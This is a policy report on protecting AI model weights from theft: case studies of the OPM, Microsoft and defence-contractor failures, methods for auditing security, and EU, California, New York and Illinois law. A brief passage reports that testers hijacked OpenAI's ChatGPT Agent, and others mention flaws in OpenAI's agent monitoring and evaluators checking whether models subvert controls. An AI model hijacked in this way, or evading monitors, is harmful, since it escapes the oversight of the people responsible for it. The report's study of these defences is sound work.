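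Congressional investigators spent a year on the case and published their findings in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). They called the agency's inaction "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*). OPM's technology was also outdated (Krebs on Security, 2016), but the agency's leaders were responsible for replacing it.

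The attackers first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. They eventually reached 5.6 million fingerprints and sensitive files on 21.5 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*. The investigators thought that basic controls and introducing better tools sooner could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft", as quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). This leaves open whether the thieves would have succeeded anyway.

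The committee's Republican staff wrote the report, and they had a political reason to blame officials of a Democratic administration. But the inspector general had issued warnings before the theft, so the criticism wasn't just hindsight.

Archuleta and Seymour had both left by the time the report appeared. New leaders could improve the systems, but victims had no way to replace their stolen fingerprints.

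### Microsoft's signing key

Microsoft's case centered on a single secret key. When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with that key. The mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can make their own tokens and open mailboxes without a password.

Careful companies therefore rotate their keys, replacing them regularly so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had good reason to expect theft. The China-linked hackers who eventually used its key, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had ties to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Investigators also connected the group to the 2011 theft of login secrets from the security company RSA.

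The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Microsoft's work on replacing old keys stalled. It was written by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body with members from government and industry that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft had created one key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key rotation for business accounts and intended to do the same for personal accounts, where staff still replaced keys by hand. Only Microsoft could do this work.

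In 2021, the manual process for rotating these keys contributed to a major outage of Microsoft's cloud, and the company stopped rotating them altogether. It hadn't finished the automatic process meant to replace the manual one, and it had no alarm for old keys. The 2016 key stayed valid for 27 months after its planned retirement.

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 used the key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key was only supposed to work for personal accounts, but Microsoft had made a second mistake by not properly updating the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart, so the key also worked for organisations' accounts.

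The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because the department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. Microsoft then examined 46 theories of how the thieves had obtained the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know. In September 2023, it had publicly described one theory as the most probable. Microsoft soon found that it had no evidence for that theory, but it corrected the statement only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

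The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Board is right that a key retired in 2021 would have been useless in 2023, but rotating keys wouldn't have prevented the theft itself. If the thieves still had a way in, they might have stolen the replacement as well.

### Defence contractors

US military contractors often hold *controlled unclassified information*, such as technical details of military equipment that aren't secret but still need protection. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Defense Department. Some of the intruders copied data out.

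Since October 2016, the department's contracts have required companies that hold such information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. A company bidding for a contract declares that it complies or will comply, with no outside check, which is known as self-attestation. A company could also satisfy the rule for a time by having a plan to meet the requirements.

The contractors had to install the protections, and the department's contracting offices had to oversee them. But the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) showed that these offices had no process for verifying compliance. They didn't even always know which contractors held the information. (DoD is the Department of Defense.)

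The auditors looked at nine contractors in detail and found deficiencies at all of them, such as weak passwords and unfixed software flaws. This shows that a company could promise to comply, fall short and keep its contract. The nine weren't chosen at random, so the result can't show how common the problems were among the department's more than 12,000 larger contractors.

Later checks gave similar results. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors, one of them on the protection of military AI technology. Four of the five found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity. The audits produced 116 recommendations to DoD officials. In October 2023, 24 recommendations about their oversight of contractors were still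 open, some for up to four years.

From late 2020, DoD contracting officers had to verify that contractors had met the standard. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, this applied only to new contracts and extensions. In October 2021, the Justice Department began pursuing contractors that lied about their security. It can demand three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and employees who know about a lie can sue on the government's behalf.

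The largest change is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors that hold this kind of information to have an outside assessor confirm that they meet the standard. Some can still assess themselves. For most companies, CMMC changes who checks the protections but leaves the requirements much the same.

### Which causes recur?

Five explanations for a stalled plan seem plausible: nobody was responsible for it, it had no deadline, it interfered with daily work, the organisation reported on itself, or failure carried no penalty. The table shows how well each fits.

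| Cause | Weapons laboratories | OPM | Microsoft | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No owner** | Yes, responsibility spread over many offices | No, the agency's leaders were responsible | Partly, no alarm told any team about old keys | Partly, overseers didn't know who held the data |
| **No deadline** | Sometimes, but officials also missed deadlines they had | Unclear | No, the retirement date passed | Partly, a plan could stand in for protection |
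| **Conflict with daily work** | Yes, open research and foreign visitors | Unclear | Yes, rotation had helped cause an outage | Unclear |
| **Self-reporting** | No, outsiders had warned for decades | No, an independent watchdog had warned | Yes | Yes, the main weakness |
| **No penalty before the harm** | Yes | Apparently | Apparently | Largely, until 2021 |

The lack of a penalty is the only explanation that fits all four cases. This is partly true by definition, since a penalty strong enough to work would have prevented the failure and kept the case off the list. But nobody in the four cases seems to have lost a job, a contract or much money over the unfinished work until after an embarrassing breach or audit.

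Microsoft had a retirement date for its key and the Energy Department had a presidential deadline, but both dates passed without consequences. A lack of deadlines therefore doesn't explain why these two plans were not carried out.

Self-reporting was the main problem with the contractors, but better information doesn't guarantee action. OPM had an independent watchdog and the laboratories had 25 years of critical reports, but neither was enough. CMMC has a better chance because a contractor that fails the assessment can lose business.

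Sensible people put security off partly because it conflicts with daily work. Customers noticed immediately when Microsoft rotated its keys and the cloud went down, but nothing visible happened for two years after the company stopped rotating them. A manager weighing a certain disruption today against a theft that may never happen will often choose to wait, and will usually seem to have been right.

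The laboratories' reforms also depended on particular officials, such as Curtis, and faded when those officials left.

### Repair after failure

Some organisations did improve after a failure. Google rebuilt its login system after the 2009 attack. Where possible, it now records every pass it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged pass even if the signature is genuine. It also replaces keys automatically where it can, and gave its staff hardware security keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on Google's own description of these changes, but it found that other major cloud companies had also responded to the same threat in their own ways. Microsoft therefore failed to do what its competitors had shown was possible.

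Once Microsoft understood what had happened, it took from 24 June to 3 July 2023 to cancel the stolen key, replace others and fix the flaw that had let the key open business accounts. An emergency repair is easier than building a permanent automatic system, but the speed suggests that priorities had been a bigger obstacle than ability. In November 2023, Microsoft announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its basic security. His praise carries some weight because he had served on the Board that criticised Microsoft.

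Repairs can also be too narrow. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had got into its corporate email. Google's improvements after 2009 made logins harder to forge, but they didn't help it notice Ding using a genuine login to copy its AI secrets.

### How well does the comparison fit AI developers?

These cases can't show how often security plans fail, because investigators looked at them after something had gone wrong or seemed to have. If 95 out of 100 plans succeeded, the official inquiries would still be mostly about the other five. Hindsight also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Microsoft must have had many unfinished security tasks in 2021, and nobody could be sure that the one involving an old key for personal email would be the one that mattered.

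Many of the failures were also more basic than any known weakness at the leading AI developers. Some defence contractors didn't enforce strong passwords, while Anthropic already uses hardware security keys and requires two people to approve access to its weights. AI companies are also younger, so they have less old technology to replace than Microsoft, whose system for personal accounts was more than 20 years old. Weights are easier to guard than the laboratories' secrets, which were in thousands of documents and in people's heads.

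Having money does not ensure that security plans are carried out. The Energy Department had an annual budget of $18 billion, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that a lack of money couldn't explain why staff could still copy secrets onto tape. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, didn't lack money either. AI developers can also afford good security, but they have to accept that it will slow down their best researchers.

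Competition makes this harder for AI developers. The laboratories competed for contracts and talented scientists, which already distracted their managers from security, but an AI developer might also go out of business because a rival is less careful, a risk the laboratories didn't face. AI development also moves faster, so a 13-month delay, like the one with Clinton's directive, would be enough for a developer to release several new models, each more worth stealing than the last.

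Microsoft's case most closely resembles large projects that a developer has started but not finished, such as moving all its researchers to restricted interfaces. Microsoft got into trouble partly because it stopped using the old, clumsy method before the new one was ready. A developer could make the same mistake by lifting a tedious approval rule because a better tool is due in a few months. The link is direct for Anthropic, because some of its weights are in Microsoft's data centres.

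Most of these organisations fixed their security only after the first theft. An AI developer that did the same would be too late to protect the stolen model, because it can't make stolen weights useless to the thieves, as Microsoft did with its stolen key by cancelling it.

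## How can an outsider check that a security standard is met?

Anyone who examined the defence contractors' login systems could see that their passwords were weak. Checking whether a criminal gang or a foreign state could steal a developer's weights is harder, because an auditor can't tell from any single setting and has to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
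|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents and interviews** | Reads plans and internal reports, questions staff | The company has a plan, and staff describe it consistently | Whether the plan works, or people follow it |
| **Inspection of controls** | Examines settings, accounts, doors and logs | A control exists and worked in the cases examined | Whether someone could get around it |
| **Simulated attacks** | Has skilled people try to steal the weights | A weakness exists, if an attack succeeds | Whether a better attacker would succeed where these failed |
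| **Remote attestation** | Checks a signed message from a chip | A genuine chip is running approved software | Whether the software has flaws, or another copy of the weights exists elsewhere |

### Interviews and inspections

Most outside reviews of AI developers so far have relied on documents and interviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of a report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

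Interviews can reveal things that no document mentions, such as a shortcut that everyone on a team uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because they can test many kinds of claims. But employees have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

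An inspection depends less on what people are willing to say, but the inspector has to look in the right place. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms. An inspector would have noticed this by asking to see the filters working there, but not by testing only the public service.

### Proof from the hardware

Remote attestation lets an auditor check from a distance what software a machine is running. It typically works like this:

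1. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The auditor sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a private key that is supposed never to leave the hardware.
4. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a program she has already reviewed. The random number proves that the answer is new, not a recording.

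An auditor could review the restricted interface to the weights once, then confirm every day that each server still runs the version she reviewed, without needing to see the weights themselves.

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to prove what software it is running, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the proof. Scher and Thiergart give the same warning about chips that use a key to prove their location. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They suggest that physical inspections can often replace technical proof that isn't ready yet. Inspectors could also look for servers that the developer forgot to list, which attestation can't reveal because it covers only the chip that produces it.

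### Why a general certificate is not enough

OpenAI's security audits follow two general standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls meet broad criteria, such as limiting access to authorised people. The more thorough version also tests whether the controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls to deal with them and reviewing the results.

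Such an audit might well have caught the contractors' weak passwords. But the company largely decides which systems the audit covers, and neither standard specifies an attacker that the controls must stop. A developer could get a certificate for the service its customers use while another copy of the weights sits on a research cluster that the auditor never examined. As a result, one certified company might be at SL1 and another at SL3.

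An auditor needs a more specific standard to test against. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' policies, sets RAND's SL3 as the security goal for several kinds of dangerous model, so an auditor would at least know which attackers to imitate. RAND's 262 controls could serve as a checklist. More detailed standards may follow, since NIST (2026) scheduled talks in July on RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 Task Force's draft and a framework for data centre security from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

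### An audit of one claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and focuses on that danger, but the method also suits security. For example, outsiders could test a developer's claim that no single employee can copy the weights.

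The auditor first has to settle what the standard's terms cover. "Employee" should include the chief executive and the system administrators, and the developer has to say whether it also includes its cloud companies' staff, a point on which Anthropic and its critics disagreed. "Copy" should include a compressed copy, and "the weights" should include backups and every copy used for research.

The outsider needs access to the logs, the approval rules, and a list of all accounts and machines that can reach the weights. She must also be free to choose whom to interview. She doesn't need the weights themselves, because the developer can put a file of random numbers, as large as the weights file, under the same protection and let her testers try to steal it.

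The fake file also lets the testers carry out the whole theft. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* tells outside hackers who gain access to model weights to stop testing, delete what they have and report it immediately. This rule is sensible for strangers, but a tester who follows it can't find out whether an alarm would have stopped the file from leaving.

The auditor next checks a sample of the access logs. Suppose they show 2,000 requests for access to the weights over the past year, each recorded as approved by a second person. She picks 60 at random and asks the requester and the approver what they did. If the approver skipped the review in 5% of all cases, the chance that her sample includes at least one such case is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If a thief made just one of the 2,000 requests, the chance that her sample includes it is only 3%. The sample is good at revealing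 sloppy habits but will probably miss a single theft, so she should also have software check all 2,000 requests for oddities, such as an approval from someone who was on holiday.

She gives her testers three accounts: an ordinary researcher's, an administrator's and a night-duty engineer's. Each tester works alone and has a month to get the fake file out.

Suppose the first two fail but the third succeeds. During an outage, an emergency account lets the night engineer approve her own request, and the resulting alarm goes only to her. This shows that the claim is false. A report that listed this as one weakness among 40 controls would be accurate but misleading.

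The developer could fix the flaw by requiring a second person's key for the emergency account and sending the alarm to another team. It should also check whether other emergency accounts work the same way.

A different tester then repeats the attack and tries variations, because the fix may block only the method described in the report. Outsiders don't always get to retest. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

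### What a failed attack proves

Even if the testers fail to get the file out in the retest, the auditor knows only that a few people couldn't steal it in the ways they tried. Simple statistics show that this may be weak evidence that the file is secure.

If *n* independent attacks each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants to know how large *p* could be before *n* failures in a row would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

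*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If five test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to 45%. Showing that a system stops 99% of attacks would take 299 failed attacks in a row. If each attack cost $10 million, like the largest of RAND's standard state operations, the audit would cost about $3 billion.

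Real tests are also rarely independent. A team that tries the same three tricks 20 times learns little after the first round.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose a hired team has a 2% chance of success per attempt and a foreign state has a 60% chance. The hired team would fail 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time. The auditor would then report an upper bound of 14%, less than a quarter of the state's real chance. More tests by the same team would lower the bound and make it more misleading.

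The difference in ability could easily be that large, because a hired team is usually a few people working for a few weeks, and it isn't allowed to bribe or blackmail anyone.

An outside test can reach a different result just because the testers spend more time on it. In 2025, a CAISI team tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new flaws but at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. The team was testing a product, not weight storage, but if it had stopped earlier, OpenAI would have received false reassurance.

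The best remedy is to give the testers a head start, such as the code and credentials that RAND wants red teams to have. An auditor can also assume that the attacker has already broken through one layer of defence, and let the testers start behind it. Their lack of zero-days then matters less, because they already have the access a zero-day would have given them.

The government could also have its own hackers test a developer's security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to enforce security standards, includes independent government penetration tests (simulated break-ins) in the strictest of its three schemes. The two voluntary schemes rely on regular scans for known flaws and periodic third-party audits, which are much less like an attack by a state.

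### Secrecy, money and expertise

A good audit report would help thieves until the developer has fixed every weakness it describes, so auditors usually give the company the full report and the public a summary. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. They could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

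Anthropic has since agreed to better terms with METR. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A public summary of a security audit could also state which claims passed testing, what grade of attacker the testers imitated and how often they tried, without showing a thief where the weaknesses are.

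Auditors can become targets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. An auditor who knew the defences of several developers would be a far more attractive target for spies. A few firms may well end up with that knowledge, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already appear to share suppliers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at all three to one outside testing company.

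Developers prefer auditors to work on their premises. At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used the company's computers, which never left the building. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

The developers are also worried about rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Barring work at two labs seems reasonable, though it would reduce the supply of experts, who are already scarce. Having employees observe could ruin the interviews, because an employee is unlikely to admit to a security shortcut in front of a colleague.

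Payment can also compromise an evaluation, because an auditor that hopes to sell the company other services has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, which includes holding no equity in the company. But Anthropic directly funds the work of one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they have other significant business.

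Nonprofits can avoid the fee by raising their own money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But the developer still chooses whom to invite, and can invite someone else next time. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike an AI developer, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. A fund that all developers paid into, with someone other than the developers assigning the auditors, would be closer to how banks are examined.

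Few people are qualified to audit protection against states, because they need to know both how intelligence services attack, which is largely secret, and how AI companies train and run models. One answer is a mixed team, such as CAISI's team for ChatGPT Agent, which combined experts in cybersecurity and AI agents. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's penetration testing and staff vetting. Government testers could protect their methods by reporting only that they got in, not how, but then the developer wouldn't know where the vulnerability was.

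Finally, an audit goes out of date. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. If each week's changes have a 1% chance of opening a new way to the weights, the chance that at least one opens within a year is about 41%. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating the relevant tests after every major change and using attestation to detect unreported changes. Evaluators who stay inside the company may also notice changes that an annual visitor would miss.

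### What developers have let outsiders check

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in such *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By the end of November, they had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Is weight security included? |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not named, but "practices" could include it |
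| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | No |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Not named |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Not named |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | Not named |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Not named, though monitoring overlaps with it |
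| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Not named |

Nearly all of this work is about how models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, which leaves out the buildings, staff and encryption keys that protect the weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tests of models and their safeguards. The security assessments behind the Financial Times story may have covered protection of the weights, but the public saw only a grade.

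The arrangements also differ in how much the evaluators may see. Six METR employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

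Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

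These limits would seriously weaken a security audit. In the emergency account example, the night engineers would be the people most likely to mention the account, but the company might not have put them on its list.

METR's position at Anthropic is more promising. Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators could verify whether it keeps its safety commitments, which include maintaining its ASL-3 protections. METR could start by asking to see the caveats that Anthropic redacted from six of its ten controls on the weights, and then tell the public whether those caveats are serious. METR specialises in evaluating AI models, so it would probably need help from professional penetration testers to test the controls.

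## What does the law require of developers?

METR can look into Anthropic's security only because Anthropic invited it. A law could require such checks and set how strong the protection must be. Lawmakers have begun to require checks, but they have mostly let developers decide how strong the protection should be.

Four sets of rules matter most, and none requires RAND's SL3 or any other fixed level of protection. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315,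 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers to stop** | Under the Code, outside groups, insiders and anyone else the developer expects | "Internal or external parties" | As in California | As in California |
| **Measures named** | None in the Act, many in the Code | None | None | None |
| **Who checks** | The European Commission | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A yearly outside auditor; the attorney general can sue |
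| **Must the developer report a theft of weights?** | Yes under the Code, within five days | Only if it leads to death or injury, within 15 days | Only if it leads to death or injury, within 72 hours | Only if it leads to death or injury, within 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
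| **Start** | Duty August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; security policy and audits January 2028 |

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a security policy. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the state threshold, poses a "systemic risk". In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they still assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be covered.

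The revenue limit spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide whose weights need protection. None of the three states would require a security policy from a start-up with $300 million in revenue and a very capable model, even though its weights would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service as a larger company's.

### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that this applies whether the company offers the model by itself or inside a product. Article 55 doesn't define "adequate", so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

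The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. A company that signs the Code must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

RAND similarly defines protection by the attacker. The Code doesn't explicitly list states, but a leading developer would have trouble claiming not to expect attacks from them. Anthropic, for example, has said that weights are becoming more attractive to steal and that it can't currently stop the most capable state attackers.

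The Code also lists measures for reaching the goal, many of which RAND recommends too:

- a register of every device and place that holds unpublished weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- output-rate limits on interfaces to the weights
- background checks on people who have access
- simulated attacks by red teams

A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose. But the Code's signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method is clearly enough to rule out the risk. This should raise the standard as better protection becomes available, which a fixed list wouldn't do. But the standard may not rise very far, because if every developer is at SL2 or SL3, each can describe that as the state of the art.

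The Code makes an exception for any model less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties during their first year. The EU AI Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. That month, the Commission asked developers about their security practices. Written answers alone can't show that the protection works. A recall could force a careless company to stop offering a model in Europe, but it couldn't recover a stolen copy.

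### California enforces the developer's own promises

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

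The law doesn't define "unreleased". It most naturally means weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. A company could argue that it means only the weights of models not yet on sale, which would leave out many of the weights worth stealing.

The most important requirement in SB 53 is probably that a large developer must "comply with" its own framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety policy mainly risked bad publicity.

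Critics say OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex than the company applied. If they are right, and if that document was part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company broke the law about a month after it took effect. A court would have to decide what the disputed wording meant.

This way of enforcing promises favours companies with vague policies. Suppose one developer promises that a second person will approve every access to its weights, and another promises only "strong access controls". An engineer at each company then approves her own request through an emergency account. The first company has broken its framework and may be fined, while the second probably hasn't broken its own, even though the weights were equally exposed.

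The developer may also redact parts of its framework to protect its cybersecurity. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

California doesn't require outside audits, so an employee may be the first to reveal that a developer has broken a promise. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the law, for example by not following its own framework. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed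 her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must give the employee who reports monthly updates on the investigation.

SB 53 may not protect a night engineer who notices a faulty emergency account, because managing such risks may not be part of her job. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

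### What New York took out

New York's law started out much stricter. An earlier version of the State Senate bill required developers to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". It also required them to commission an annual independent audit and barred them from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report a theft of weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

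The bill still included the reporting duty when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. New York amended the law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

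The amended text does not require audits, ban unreasonably risky releases or mention sophisticated attackers. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, correctly states that developers must publish and follow plans that cover cybersecurity "to prevent model theft". However, each developer decides how much protection its plan contains.

One advantage of similar rules in both states is that a developer can write one policy instead of two. METR (2025) has marked which parts of its policy template come from the EU's Code and which from SB 53, so a single document could serve both.

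New York is still slightly stricter than California. Developers have to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law, including additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to bring back a duty to report thefts. It would have more trouble requiring a particular level of security, since the law mostly concerns what developers publish and report.

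### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their compliance. SB 315 is the first US law to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

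The law addresses several problems that have affected voluntary evaluations. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The rule on financial interests might exclude a firm like Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, but the law doesn't define "financial interest".

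The auditor has to report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- how good the internal controls are, and whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the method, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a copy with the permitted redactions. If the developer removes the details of a weakness to protect its cybersecurity, these officials may know no more than the public about how serious the weakness is.

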